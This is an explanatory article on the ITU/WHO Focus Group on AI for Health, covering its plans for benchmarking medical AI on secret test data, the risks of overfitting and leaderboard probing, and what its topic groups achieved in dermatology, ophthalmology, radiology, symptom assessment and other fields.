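# The ITU/WHO Focus Group on AI for Health: topic groups, benchmarking platform and Open Code Initiative

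## What was the Focus Group on AI for Health, and how did it plan to test models?

The ITU/WHO Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health (FG-AI4H) was an international expert group that worked from July 2018 to September 2023 on a common way of testing medical AI. Two United Nations agencies ran it jointly: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which is responsible for information and communication technologies, and the World Health Organization (WHO). Anyone could take part for free. The group dealt with models that make or support a diagnosis, sort patients by urgency (triage) or suggest a treatment. It wanted an independent party to test these models on patient cases their developers had never seen.

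Formally, the group belonged to ITU-T, ITU's standardization sector, whose permanent committees, called study groups, write its standards. ITU describes a focus group as an "arms-length" entity with a short-term charter and considerable control over its own methods, membership and funding. Its documents are not binding, so FG-AI4H could design a test but could not require companies to take it. Focus group documents become ITU-T Recommendations, ITU's formal standards, only if the parent study group adopts them through its own approval procedure. According to ITU's summary of its current rules (2024), study groups have commonly had to rework these documents because focus group members often had no experience of writing technical specifications.

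Study Group 16 (now Study Group 21), the parent group, founded the focus group at a meeting in Ljubljana, Slovenia, on 9–20 July 2018. It approved the mandate, ITU's *FG-AI4H Terms of Reference* (2018), on the last day. The focus group first met in Geneva that September. It later obtained a two-year extension, which ITU recorded in a progress report, and in January 2022 it asked for more time in ITU's *FG-AI4H progress report* (2022). It closed on 30 September 2023, after 19 full meetings.

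ITU's final report, *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, describes 24 topic groups, each for one disease or medical field, and seven working groups for matters common to all fields: clinical evaluation, assessment methods, data handling, ethics, regulation, outreach and operations. A separate team, the Open Code Initiative (OCI), wrote the software for the tests. ITU acknowledges that two grants from Fondation Botnar, a Swiss foundation, made possible both the software and meetings that included participants from low- and middle-income countries. At the end, the focus group gave its parent 36 finished documents, which it called deliverables (DEL).

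### The plan of 2018

The testing plan relies on the fact that a medical AI model maps an input to an output. According to *Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health* (Salathé, Wiegand and Wenzel, 2018), the input may be an image, a text, a heart trace or a set of coded symptoms, and the output may be a code for a diagnosis or treatment, or a triage tag. Anyone who has a set of inputs and their correct answers can score the model without knowing how it works. Developers could therefore keep their code private, and the group would not need to standardize algorithms, which it explicitly did not intend to do.

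The correct answer for a test case is its ground truth. In medicine it usually comes from doctors or from a later, confirmed diagnosis, so it is only as reliable as the people or procedures that produced it. A benchmark compares models on a fixed task, using a fixed set of these cases and a fixed scoring rule. The main danger is overfitting. A model trained on the test cases can memorize the answers, score well, and still fail on new patients. Salathé and colleagues therefore put a secret test set at the core of the framework.

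Their procedure has six steps.

1. FG-AI4H helps to create public data sets wherever it can, so that many developers are able to take part.
2. Developers train their models on these data and on any private data they have, working to a clear problem definition that includes the measure of success.
3. They submit the trained model to a benchmarking platform (crowdAI, a website for machine learning contests, is the example), which checks minimum conditions such as run time and memory.
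4. The platform runs the eligible model on the secret test set, which subgroups of FG-AI4H create and govern.
5. The platform returns the results to the developer, who can use them to improve the model.
6. A central leaderboard compares the models, or the platform reports a pass or a fail.

Salathé and colleagues proposed measuring how well a health professional scores on the same cases as the models, then using that score as a reference to set one pass mark for models that support a doctor's decision and another for models that operate alone. They also wanted to define acceptable ways for a model to fail, such as alerting a human when its confidence falls below a threshold. Their proposal was a broad overview that left the details to the group's later work.

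### Which data the group would accept

The group discussed criteria for test data at its first meeting, and the resulting document, ITU's *Draft criteria for data to be accepted by the Focus Group*, already centres on the undisclosed test set. The finished version, ITU's *Data requirements* (2023), or DEL5.1, dates only from March 2023, half a year before the group closed. It divides the data a trusted source submits ("received data") into a part that the group may publish, to show developers the format or to give them training material, and a remainder that stays private.

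The mandatory rules require donors to describe how they acquired the data in enough detail for an independent institution to collect more of the same kind. Donors must also name who set the ground truth, have an independent specialist check it, declare conflicts of interest and show that the law permits the use. They must disclose who has had access to the secret part, who has it now and who will have it later. Other rules apply only in some cases. Data from patients require informed written consent, a procedure for protecting privacy and, where applicable, approval by an ethics committee. The remaining rules are only recommendations. One is to describe likely biases. For example, a hospital's recorded diagnoses may lean towards what health insurers reimburse. Another is to have enough cases for a statistically valid result, which is surprisingly not mandatory even though the meaning of every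 score depends on it.

DEL5.1 acknowledges that institutions with good medical data often build models too, which creates a conflict of interest when they donate test data. If a donor's model is tested on the donor's own cases, the test is invalid. If donors are barred from taking part, fewer will donate. If each model is tested only on other donors' cases, donors who compete have a reason to contribute cases that are as difficult as possible, or even wrongly labelled. ITU offers no solution and leaves the problem to the topic drivers, the people who led the topic groups. The independent check of the ground truth would presumably catch wrong labels, but it would not catch correctly labelled cases that a donor chose because they were unusually hard.

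The group described its test procedure in ITU's *Artificial intelligence technical test specification* (2023), or DEL7.2, edited by Auss Abbood of Germany's Robert Koch Institute. The procedure covers submitting the trained model, running it on the undisclosed data and calculating the scores. The specification assumes black-box testing, in which the tester compares the model's outputs with the expected outputs without knowing its inner workings. This is because the algorithm may be a company's intellectual property, and even an open one may have so many parameters that reading it explains little.

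Some models give their exact results only with particular software libraries and graphics hardware, so DEL7.2 treats a model and its environment as one unit, even when the model is submitted as a black box. It also recommends testing whether a model works equally well on data from different machines, because most medical training datasets come from a single institution and reflect the characteristics of its devices. Average accuracy is not a sufficient measure, because a model that is usually right but highly confident when wrong can be worse in a clinic than a slightly less accurate model that indicates when its results are uncertain.

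### Three ways of running a test

This leaves open where to bring the model and the data together. Slides for an early draft, ITU's *DEL07* (2020), list three options, and the finished document, ITU's *Artificial intelligence for health evaluation considerations* (2023), develops them.

| | Closed environment | Via an interface | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On the servers of a trusted third party | On the developer's own computer | In each hospital that holds test data |
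| Who could see the model | The third party | Only the developer | The hospitals, unless the packaging shields it |
| Who sees the test inputs | The third party | The third party and the developer | The hospital that owns them |
| What can leak | Trade secrets; hints about the data through scores and error messages | The test inputs themselves | The model or traces of its training data; test data, if the model can send messages out |

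The group preferred the closed environment and specified it in the most detail. The developer uploads the model in a standard package. The platform starts a fresh container, a sealed software environment with no connection to the Internet or to other submissions. It feeds the model the test inputs without their labels and collects its answers. A separate program that the model cannot access then compares the answers with the ground truth. Many machine learning contests give participants the inputs and hide only the labels. ITU's DEL07 rules this out because a participant could hire experts to label the inputs and then tune the model to those labels. But the closed environment requires developers to trust the host with their product, and DEL07 concedes that commercial products cannot always be submitted or easily packaged.

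Testing via an interface removes that worry because the model stays on the developer's own systems, and the platform sends it one case after another over the Internet. The topic group on symptom assessment chose this route. However, the developer receives every test input and can store it. According to DEL07, the organizers therefore need new test cases for every round and must test all competitors at the same time. Each competitor may enter only one model, since the inputs sent to one could otherwise be used to help a second. Writing new cases with reliable answers is expensive, and the document tentatively suggests that software might generate realistic ones.

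*MedBench v4* (2025) describes a more recent platform, already in operation, for testing Chinese medical models. It sends randomized items to a model's online interface, rotates its tests and limits the rate of submissions. Users can also download a random portion of the test, run the model themselves and upload the answers. The ground truth stays on the server, but the inputs are exposed, which should be avoided by the standard of DEL07. Rotation and rate limits reduce the damage from this exposure but do not eliminate it.

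In the federated approach, each hospital runs the model on its own patients' records and reports only the scores. This suits privacy law and avoids transferring large files, but it means that developers must trust the hospitals rather than the reverse. A hospital could copy the model, or feed it many cases and train an imitation on its answers. It could also alter its test data to make a competitor look bad. ITU's DEL07 therefore calls for sealed containers, a record of when and how often the model has been run, and proof that all models processed the same data.

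MedPerf, an open platform from a consortium around the non-profit MLCommons, applied federated benchmarking outside the focus group. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023) describe how it works in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*. A benchmark committee defines the clinical task and supplies containers for converting each hospital's data to a common format, running a model and scoring the results. Model owners add their own containers. Each hospital downloads the containers, runs them locally and decides whether to upload the results. The central server stores only the scores and the records needed to coordinate the work, not data or code. In a 2022 contest on outlining brain tumours in scans, MedPerf ran 41 models at 32 sites on six continents.

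That is good evidence that federated testing is feasible on a large scale, but weaker evidence that it would work in the competitive setting that worried the focus group. Protection of the models was still in development when Karargyris and colleagues published, and two of their pilot studies used public data. Hospitals' right to approve results before upload is sensible for privacy, but it also lets them withhold embarrassing scores. MedPerf's narrow purpose also helps protect privacy. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) criticises it for supporting only evaluation and no joint training of models, but scores reveal far less about patients than the model updates that hospitals exchange in training.

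### Why a secret test set is not enough

All three arrangements protect the test cases, more or less. They do not protect against luck, if developers may submit many times and see a score after each attempt. Take an invented example. A developer prepares 200 variants of a model, each of which would be right for exactly 80% of all patients, and the platform scores every variant on 500 secret cases. The standard error of one such score, that is, its typical distance from the true value, is

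√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) ≈ 0.018,

or about 1.8 percentage points. Most variants will land between 78% and 82%. But the highest of 200 independent scores lies on average about 2.7 standard errors above the true value, and so the best variant will show something near 85%. The developer picks it, in perfectly good faith, and the leaderboard reports a gain of five points that no patient will ever notice. On fresh cases the model falls back to 80%.

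Nobody in this example has seen a test case, so nobody could have memorized the answers. The developer can still select the variant that happens to suit the secret set best, because each returned score reveals a little about that set. The example exaggerates the effect somewhat, since real variants of one model make many of the same mistakes and their scores spread less. Limiting submissions or enlarging the test set reduces the effect. If the developer may submit only five variants, the expected best score drops to about 82%. If the test set has 5,000 cases, the expected best score is under 82% even with all 200 variants.

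The group recognized in ITU's DEL07 that developers can overfit a model even to hidden data when they can see which adjustments raise its score. DEL07 requires the platform to let organizers limit the number of submissions, but it doesn't specify a limit. Limiting submissions conflicts with the 2018 plan to give developers feedback. It also conflicts with a proposal in DEL07 to re-test models automatically whenever their makers update them, to check that performance has not slipped. Each re-test makes the test set less secret unless someone keeps adding new cases.

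Developers can also extract information on purpose, a practice called leaderboard probing. DEL7.2 mentions dummy models, written only to discover properties of the hidden data. For example, if a program answers "healthy" for every case, its accuracy equals the share of healthy patients in the test set. DEL7.2 recommends that organizers try such attacks on their own scoring rules beforehand. It also repeats a principle of ordinary software testing, that tests become less able to find defects unless testers change them regularly. Yet the same document treats some overfitting as something to optimize. It describes how to train a classifier to tell training cases from test cases, so that developers can adapt a model if the two differ. This would require access to the test inputs, which DEL07 forbids developers to have.

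### Does a good score help patients?

Even with sound data, a fresh test set and no cheating, a benchmark score may not mean much. In *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026) argue that medical AI relies too heavily on static benchmarks, which are standard data sets not tied to any particular clinic. Treatment guidelines change, patient populations drift, and hospitals differ in staff, equipment and routine, so a higher score often brings no benefit in practice. They want evaluation to be local, specific to the clinical task, continuous, open about the values behind its measures, and shared with the communities it affects.

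Their main example is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from Epic, the American maker of hospital record software. When outside researchers tested it on other patients, it reached an AUROC of 0.63, far below what Epic had advertised. This figure is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher risk than a random patient without it, and random guessing would give 0.5. The case is a reason not to trust a score from one population in another. It does not undermine the focus group's idea, because the problem was found by independent testing on data from outside the model's development, which is more or less what FG-AI4H proposed to make routine.

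The group had addressed this kind of objection three years before it was raised. ITU's DEL07 admits that technical criteria may be clinically irrelevant, and it places the benchmark in the middle of a cycle: define the task and its intended use, collect test data, run the benchmark, move models that score well on to clinical trials or field tests, and monitor them in daily use. The monitoring results should inform the next selection of test cases.

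ITU's *Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (2023), or DEL7.4, gives more detail on the later stages of testing and divides evaluation into four phases. Evaluators first ask what the model is for and whether AI suits the problem. They then test it on data, including data from places not used in its training, and compare it with current care. The third phase is a clinical study, ideally a randomized trial, because an accurate diagnostic tool does not necessarily improve patients' outcomes. A doctor may ignore the tool or trust it too much. The fourth phase is monitoring, which continues for as long as the product is in use, partly because some harms appear late. A wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment and then to a bad outcome, by which time it may be hard to trace the cause back to the software.

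This answers much of the objection, and the two sides disagree less than it seems. Bielick and colleagues also regard measured performance as an essential foundation. They report that only 61% of 2,425 American hospitals using predictive models check accuracy on their own patients, and that well-resourced health systems do so more often than those serving the most vulnerable. They suggest that similar hospitals pool their data to test models for rare conditions, and they call for public infrastructure to support local evaluation. A federated platform could provide that infrastructure. It is still needed, since only a limited proportion of the hundreds of existing medical models have undergone rigorous external validation or a prospective clinical study, according to *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, a scoping review of July 2026.

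Disagreement remains over how far a benchmark can replace the later phases. ITU's DEL7.4 suggests that once a clinical study has confirmed one model, it may be possible to infer the likely clinical performance of an equivalent model from an equally good score on the same kind of data. This is attractive because trials are slow and software changes monthly. But two models with the same accuracy can fail on different patients, and doctors may use them differently, so the inference depends on a link between score and benefit that Bielick and colleagues say is often missing.

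## What did the topic groups produce for each medical field?

FG-AI4H left the details of each test to its topic groups, because a heart trace and a photograph of a mole need different test cases and scoring rules. A group began with a proposal. In 2018, for example, Arun Shroff, of the companies Medindia and Xtend.AI, suggested using AI to detect diabetic eye disease early. The focus group accepted his proposal in New York that November. It created an ophthalmology group in Lausanne in January 2019, with Shroff as topic driver, according to ITU's *TDD update (TG-Ophthalmo)* (2022), a late draft of that group's document. ITU then published an open call for members.

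The topic drivers coordinated the writing. Several came from companies active in the field, such as Ada Health for symptom assessment, Tencent Healthcare for endoscopy and Infervision for chest scans. They brought practical knowledge, but they also helped design tests that might one day be used to evaluate their own companies' products.

Each group wrote a topic description document. The common template was ITU's *Updated Topic description document (TDD) template* (2020), known as J-105. The focus group approved it in November 2020 after two rounds of consultation, replacing a shorter outline from January 2019. Groups first had to define the AI task, including its inputs and outputs. They then described the gold standard (how doctors solve the task without AI, and how well), existing AI products, and earlier benchmarks, including developers' internal tests. The central chapter covered each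 version of the group's own benchmark, including its data format, labels, source of hidden test cases, metrics and software. Other chapters covered ethics and regulation, and contributors had to declare conflicts of interest. ITU's *FG-AI4H Documents* (2022) lists a further revision from December 2022, but ITU's overview of the topic groups three months later still treats J-105 as final.

Much of the template was ready-made text with green placeholders for the name of the disease. The dermatology group kept a prewritten paragraph stating that the document covers benchmarking methods, down to their technical implementation, and summarizes the benchmarking runs, although the group had neither. The summary of the radiology document refers to a benchmark for "symptom assessment", presumably copied from another group's text. The introductions therefore don't reliably show what a group did.

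### Fifteen documents from 24 groups

The overview, ITU's *AI4H use cases* (2023), counts 24 topic groups and marks 15 of them as having produced an approved document. The publication list, ITU's *FG-AI4H*, shows the same 15:

- dermatology, ophthalmology, radiology, endoscopy and dentistry
- malaria, tuberculosis and outbreak detection
- maternal and child health, neurological disorders, musculoskeletal medicine and falls among the elderly
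- symptom assessment, point-of-care diagnostics and traditional medicine

Nine groups did not finish a document. They covered cardiovascular disease, bacterial infection and antimicrobial resistance, histopathology (the study of tissue under a microscope), psychiatry, snakebite, chest CT, falsified medicine, diabetes, and human reproduction and fertility. Their drafts remain on ITU's collaboration site. ITU calls the other 15 groups "mature" in its final report, which means only that they progressed far enough to prepare a document.

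Several general documents that the groups were supposed to build on never appeared either. DEL7, on evaluation, was published along with DEL7.2, on technical testing, and DEL7.4, on clinical evaluation. The publication list lacks DEL7.1, on the evaluation process, DEL7.3, a playbook for the trial audits, and DEL7.5, on the assessment platform. ITU's *Topic description document for the Topic Group on AI-based Dermatology (TG-Derma)* (2023), or DEL10.2, confirms in an editorial note that the focus group planned all three but did not approve them for publication. (The note wrongly includes DEL7 itself.) The note also lists DEL5.2, on acquiring data, and DEL5.6, on sharing data. The lack of those two documents may have mattered more to the topic groups, since the groups found hidden test data the hardest thing to get.

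### Dermatology: no benchmark

For dermatology, DEL10.2 names four kinds of task: classifying skin diseases, outlining lesions in an image, grading severity and recommending treatment. It leaves the target diseases, data sets and metrics for each task to later work, so it does not specify a benchmark that others could run. The dermatology group did not run one itself.

The document gives two options for establishing the ground truth. A panel of experienced dermatologists can agree on a diagnosis after reviewing the clinical data, tissue samples and other tests, or the organizers can use an existing image collection that dermatologists have already labelled. A diagnosis from a tissue sample is much stronger evidence of skin cancer than an opinion on a photograph, so a benchmark would have to record how each label was made.

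In DEL10.2, the chapter on the group's own benchmark consists of a list of other FG-AI4H documents, and the chapters on the overall discussion and on regulation end with a note that they will be completed later. The document repeatedly leaves decisions to "future meetings", but the focus group approved it on 15 September 2023, two weeks before closing, so those meetings could not take place. ITU's guide for newcomers had described internal and external peer review of completed documents, but DEL10.2 still had unfinished chapters when it was approved.

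A lack of people explains much of this. According to DEL10.2, the focus group created the dermatology group only in September 2022, and its two active members were the topic drivers, Harsha Jayakody of the Sri Lankan company Flash Health and Ivy Lee of the American Academy of Dermatology. They spent the remaining meetings presenting national strategies in Tanzania and Great Britain and existing apps, including Elza, a Sri Lankan app that rates cosmetic skin concerns. An earlier ITU draft traces the topic to a proposal that the research institute Fraunhofer Portugal made in answer to the focus group's first call. That proposal was more concrete than the field's final plan. It specified a phone image as the input and a diagnosis as the output, and it named public and private data sets.

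### Ophthalmology: a benchmark without test data

The ophthalmology group covered five conditions and made the most progress on diabetic retinopathy, the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults. In this disease, diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Early treatment can delay or prevent vision loss, but many countries don't have enough specialists to screen everyone at risk.

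The task is well suited to a benchmark. The model receives a photograph of each retina, possibly with the patient's age, sex and years with diabetes. It returns a code from 0 to 5: unreadable image, no retinopathy, mild, moderate, severe, or proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage. It also reports separately whether the patient has diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that can occur at any stage. In a simpler version, the model reports only whether the patient needs a referral, which applies from the moderate stage upwards or whenever edema is present. An ophthalmologist, optometrist or trained grader provides the ground truth by looking for signs such as small bleeds and applying one of two established severity scales. Because the ground truth is a human reading of the same kind of photograph, the benchmark can't show that a model detects more than its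 graders do.

For the grades, the group added quadratic weighted kappa to its metrics. This measures agreement beyond chance and penalizes large errors more than small ones:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)².

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of images that the graders put in grade i and the model put in grade j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, given how often the graders and the model use each grade. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Mistaking proliferative retinopathy (5) for a healthy eye (1) carries 16 times the weight of an error of one grade, which is roughly what a doctor would want. The code for unreadable images (0) does not fit this scale, because rejecting a photograph of proliferative retinopathy as unreadable would carry a weight of 25, more than calling the eye healthy. Organizers would have to score unreadable images separately.

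Finding hidden test images was much harder than specifying the task. In July 2019 Shroff discussed a contribution with EyePACS, an American telemedicine company with more than five million retinal images, and the company expressed interest. That November, members again noted the need for undisclosed data. INSIGHT, a British eye data hub led by the National Health Service, later agreed in principle but required a formal application, which the group started. Participation was also uneven. The September 2022 draft lists 24 members from companies, hospitals and universities in several countries, but nobody attended an online meeting that Shroff called before the January 2020 meeting in Brasília.

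Meanwhile the group worked with the focus group's audit team to prepare the test. The group's members drafted a checklist for auditing a model, registered on the audit platform, and set up and took part in a practice contest there. In this contest, which used text predictions, participants uploaded a file of answers for the platform to compare with a file of correct labels. By September 2022 the group had completed every section of its audit report and was waiting for feedback.

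In the final report, ITU lists two remaining tasks: testing a packaged model with images and obtaining an undisclosed test set. The practice contest had shown that the members could operate the platform and that it could compare two files, but it could not show how well any model recognizes retinopathy in unfamiliar patients. The 2018 proposal had led to a clear task, a suitable metric and a place to run the test, but there was no undisclosed patient data to run it on.

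### Radiology: one run on hidden data

The radiology group is the clearest example of a topic group that scored a model on data its developers had not seen. ITU's *Topic Description Document for the Topic Group on AI for radiology (TG-Radiology)* (2023), or DEL10.12, describes a trial in diagnosing COVID-19 from 917 chest X-rays from Mahajan Imaging, an Indian provider. A laboratory test (RT-PCR) had confirmed the infection in 436 patients, and the other 481 were negative.

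The ground truth has the advantage of not depending on a radiologist's opinion. But the laboratory test detects the virus, and an infected patient may have normal lungs, so even an ideal reader of X-rays would miss some positive cases. The trial ran on the Open Code Initiative's audit platform, where Darlington Akogo, the topic driver and head of the Ghanaian company minoHealth AI Labs, had set up the contest. Akogo's slide deck *Topic Group on AI for Radiology* lists the metrics: accuracy, AUROC, precision (the share of the model's positive diagnoses that are correct), recall (the share of infected patients it finds) and F1, which combines precision and recall. Accuracy alone would mean little here, since 52% of the patients were negative.

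DEL10.12 shows the results only in a picture of the platform and does not discuss them. Its results chapter contains only the template's instruction to insert the reports there. The trial shows that the group could obtain hidden images and have the platform score a model on them, which the ophthalmologists had not managed, but it is very little help to a hospital deciding which model to buy.

#### Scores by region, sex and age

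The group's main idea, proposed by Akogo and colleagues, was a platform for testing models on any kind of X-ray and any condition, with separate scores for different groups of patients. A model from Ghana, for example, would get separate scores for patients in Ghana, West Africa, Africa and the world. Within each area, the platform would show the AUROC by sex, by age group and by combinations such as women of a certain age. For comparison, radiologists from the same area would read the same images without seeing the labels. A separate panel of experts would check images donated by hospitals and make sure that difficult cases were included.

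Such detail is useful because a single average would hide a drop in performance at new hospitals. DEL10.12 cites a study by Zech and colleagues in which models for detecting pneumonia reached an area under the curve of 0.93–0.94 at the hospitals where they had been trained, but only 0.75–0.89 elsewhere. With detailed results, a developer who wants to sell a model in a neighbouring country could see beforehand whether it is likely to work there.

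Judy Gichoya of Emory University contributed a summary to the document of experiments in which models recognized patients' self-reported race from medical images, which human experts cannot do. The average AUC was 0.97 on chest X-rays and 0.95 on images from other institutions. A model could therefore treat racial groups differently without the radiologist noticing. Gichoya and colleagues recommend checking performance by race as well as by sex and age, but the proposed platform has no category for race. Location is at best a crude substitute for race, especially within a diverse country.

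Finer categories also need far more data. If a model is right for 90% of patients and the platform has 20 images from a country, the standard error of its accuracy is about 7 percentage points, even before dividing the images by sex or age. When samples are small, the proposal would drop categories, for example by reporting results only by continent and worldwide. That is sensible, but it removes detail where data are scarce, often in the places the group most wanted to help.

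A more serious problem is that developers would see the test inputs, which DEL07 does not allow. They would download the test images, run the model themselves and upload a table of answers. This protects their product, and the platform would withhold the patients' age, sex and location to prevent identification. The first version was also to cover 12 chest diseases found in three public X-ray collections. If the platform took its test images from those collections, developers might already have trained on them. The group considered vetting participants in person at a local WHO or ITU office, which would exclude fake companies but not real ones that cheat.

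DEL10.12 describes a second "audit trial", in which minoHealth compared two of its own systems with four radiologists on 100 chest X-rays from Ghana, Vietnam and the United States. For an enlarged heart, the systems reached an AUROC of 0.90 and 0.97, against 0.77–0.87 for the radiologists. For fluid around the lungs, they reached 0.97 and 0.91, against 0.75–0.86. These results are encouraging for Ghana, which has 34 radiologists by the document's count, but the test was not independent. minoHealth built the systems, collected the 59 Ghanaian images and ran the comparison. The AUROC may also overstate the systems' advantage. A model gives each image a graded score, but if the radiologists answered only yes or no, their curve has a single point and a smaller area under it.

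### What the other fields reached

The malaria group, led by Rose Nakasi of Makerere University in Uganda, had a functioning test program and labelled images. Its task was to find malaria parasites in photographs of blood smears. ITU reports a third version of the benchmark with 1,182 annotated images, and a plan to collect undisclosed images from various health facilities and have doctors read the same images for comparison. The platform was still under development. According to ITU, no AI system for diagnosing malaria had been certified, partly because existing systems raised false alarms on undisclosed data, so undisclosed test images would have been particularly useful.

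In maternal and child health, the group compared ways of predicting which newborns will die, using a registry of 500,000 pregnancies in eight countries. Preliminary results favored a model trained on all the countries' records over models trained on one country's, because the combined sample was larger and more varied. This is useful for health ministries with few records of their own. According to ITU, the best algorithm the group tried was LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. However, the group trained the algorithms itself, and ITU's summary does not mention a hidden test set or models from outside developers.

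The neurology group tested tools for diagnosing dementia from brain scans and memory scores, and found its early results promising but limited by small data sets. ITU's summaries for tuberculosis, endoscopy, musculoskeletal medicine and traditional medicine describe plans and requirements rather than results. For point-of-care diagnostics, ITU mentions ongoing validation studies of cervical cancer screening with a portable digital microscope.

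The outbreak group planned to predict diarrhoeal disease in eThekwini, South Africa, from case counts, tests for pathogens in water, and satellite data. It worked with simulated data while the real data collection was still being planned. When the group submitted its document, the simulation was unfinished and the group did not yet have legal clearance to share the output, so ITU could publish no results. This experience suggests that artificial data, which DEL07 had suggested generating for other benchmarks that lacked test data, can still need legal clearance.

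The dental group was one of two groups that produced things that are useful without a benchmark. It published a checklist for authors and reviewers of AI studies in 2021. In 2023 it published an ethics framework with its own checklist and a core curriculum for teaching dental professionals about AI. None of these needs secret data or a company's cooperation.

The falls group proposed comparing models differently, by searching systematically for existing data sets and pooling the individual records of all participants instead of collecting new test cases. Its members wrote a protocol for predicting falls with wearable motion sensors, obtained preliminary results and published a commentary in the journal *Age and Ageing*. Pooling records from many studies gives larger and more varied samples than any one hospital could provide. The weakness is that the researchers who ran the original studies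 have already seen their own part of the data, and some of them built the models being compared.

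## Why did the symptom-checker benchmark never test a real product?

Unlike most other topic groups, the symptom assessment group had companies with finished products and engineers to build a benchmark. A symptom checker is an app that asks about a health problem, follows up with further questions, lists conditions that might explain the symptoms, and advises how urgently to seek care. Henry Hoffmann of Ada Health, a German maker of such an app, led the group from January 2019, and Martin Cansdale of the British company Healthily later joined him. Their final document, ITU's *Topic Description Document for the Topic Group on Symptom assessment (TG-Symptom)* (2023), or DEL10.14, describes every version of the benchmark in detail.

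The group had nine independent contributors and 22 member companies, including Babylon Health, Baidu and Infermedica. Only three companies and two independents were still active in 2023. ITU attributes part of the decline to the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew many companies into other work. In early 2020, when 14 companies had joined, Ada Health's *Progress towards an MVP to globally benchmark AI symptom assessments* promised a test of members' actual AI with real-world data later that year. That test never took place, and the benchmark only ran on toy AIs, simple programs that members wrote to try it out.

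### From a model of abdominal pain to coded cases

Each test case was a case vignette, a short description of a patient's age, sex, main complaint and other symptoms, with each symptom marked present, absent or unsure. A program received the whole vignette at once and returned a ranked list of conditions and one of three levels of urgency: self-care, primary care or emergency care. It could also answer "uncertain".

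At a meeting in London in July 2019, the group's doctors drew up a small model of abdominal pain to produce vignettes. The model linked 11 conditions, such as appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, to ten symptoms, and the doctors rated the strength of each link with one to three crosses. Software then generated patients by drawing an age and a sex, picking a condition according to how common it was in the model, and picking symptoms according to the crosses. Each cross added 30 percentage points to a symptom's probability. The software also left out some symptoms and marked others as unsure. The doctors added 12 cases of their own.

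The group's platform tested the toy AIs through an interface, so they stayed on the companies' own servers. At a second workshop, in Berlin that October, the group changed how its model represented symptoms. The first version had treated "sharp lower quadrant pain" as a single symptom, and a real benchmark built that way might have needed millions of such combinations. The new version separated the symptom from its attributes, such as its location, its character and the time since it began. The group also rebuilt the platform to send one case at a time. This was a step towards sending each case to all competitors simultaneously with a short time limit, which would leave companies little chance to pass cases to one another.

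In the last versions, 3.0 and 3.1, scoring moved to the Open Code Initiative's platform. The platform could not yet reach programs on the companies' servers, so a script collected the answers and Hoffmann's side uploaded them as files. These versions were also a trial of a common encoding for the cases. It took its terms from SNOMED CT, a large medical vocabulary that gives every symptom and disease a number, and its structure from FHIR, a standard format for health data.

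### What the scores measured

M1, M3 and M10 are the shares of cases in which the correct condition was among a program's first one, three or ten suggestions. M10 is almost useless here, since a program that listed ten of the 11 conditions at random would include the correct one 91% of the time.

The benchmark counted as correct the condition from which the software had generated the case. The group recognized that this could penalize sensible answers. If a patient has a brain tumour but reports only a headache, a program should suggest something common, such as a cold, but it would lose the point. The case format therefore had separate fields for the true condition and the one to expect from the evidence, but the generated example in DEL10.14 has appendicitis in both.

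Triage accuracy is the share of cases with exactly the right level of urgency. Triage similarity gives partial credit:

similarity = 1 − |a − b| / 2,

where a is the program's level and b the expected one, counted as 0 for self-care, 1 for primary care and 2 for emergency care. An answer one level off earns 0.5. "Uncertain" earns nothing, or 0.2 in a softer version of the score. The formula treats both directions alike, so sending an emergency patient to a family doctor costs no more than the reverse. The group itself argued for measuring safe advice and overcautious advice separately, but it did not build this into any trial version.

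### The toy AI results

The group generated 1,000 cases from the Berlin model and reported scores on 100 of them.

| Toy AI | M1 | M3 | M10 | Triage accuracy | Triage similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, version 1.1 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Infermedica | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Healthily | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Random guesser | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
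| Ada, version 1.2 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.945 |
| Ada, version 1.2, with SNOMED/FHIR | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.925 |

With 100 cases, the standard error of an M1 of 0.77 is

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 100) ≈ 0.04.

The gap of 0.03 between Ada's program and the other two is smaller than that, so M1 does not clearly separate the three. Triage accuracy separates them somewhat better, with Healthily's 0.74 about 2.6 standard errors of the difference below Ada's 0.88. Scoring all 1,000 cases would have reduced the standard error of M1 to 0.013, and generating cases takes almost no resources.

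Even a clear win would not have shown how good a company's product was. Every participant knew the model that generated the cases, and Ada's toy AI used it to estimate which condition was most likely. According to DEL10.14, no program could beat this approach in the long run. The toy AI's M1 of about 0.77 is therefore close to the highest long-run score possible, which depends on how much the symptoms of the 11 conditions overlap.

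The random guesser's scores are harder to explain. Chance alone should give it an M1 of about 0.09. The group noticed that its score of 0.04 was too low and wanted someone to rule out an error in the scoring code. Bad luck could explain four hits where nine are expected, since that would happen about one time in twenty. It could not explain an M10 of 0.11 if the program really named ten different conditions. Perhaps the program returned shorter lists, in which case the other rows are sound. Scores from the group's own computers matched those from the platform, but the same script produced both, so any mistake in it would have affected both.

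### Cases that every program can read

The companies all had internal benchmarks already, but they couldn't read one another's cases because each had built its own vocabulary of symptoms. Hoffmann and Cansdale called case encoding "the actual challenge" in their slides *Topic group "Symptom Assessment"* (ITU, July 2023). The group didn't have the means to create a new shared vocabulary. SNOMED was the most complete one available, but it leans towards what doctors record and lacks many symptoms that patients report. After version 2.2, the group decided to solve the encoding problem before building another benchmark.

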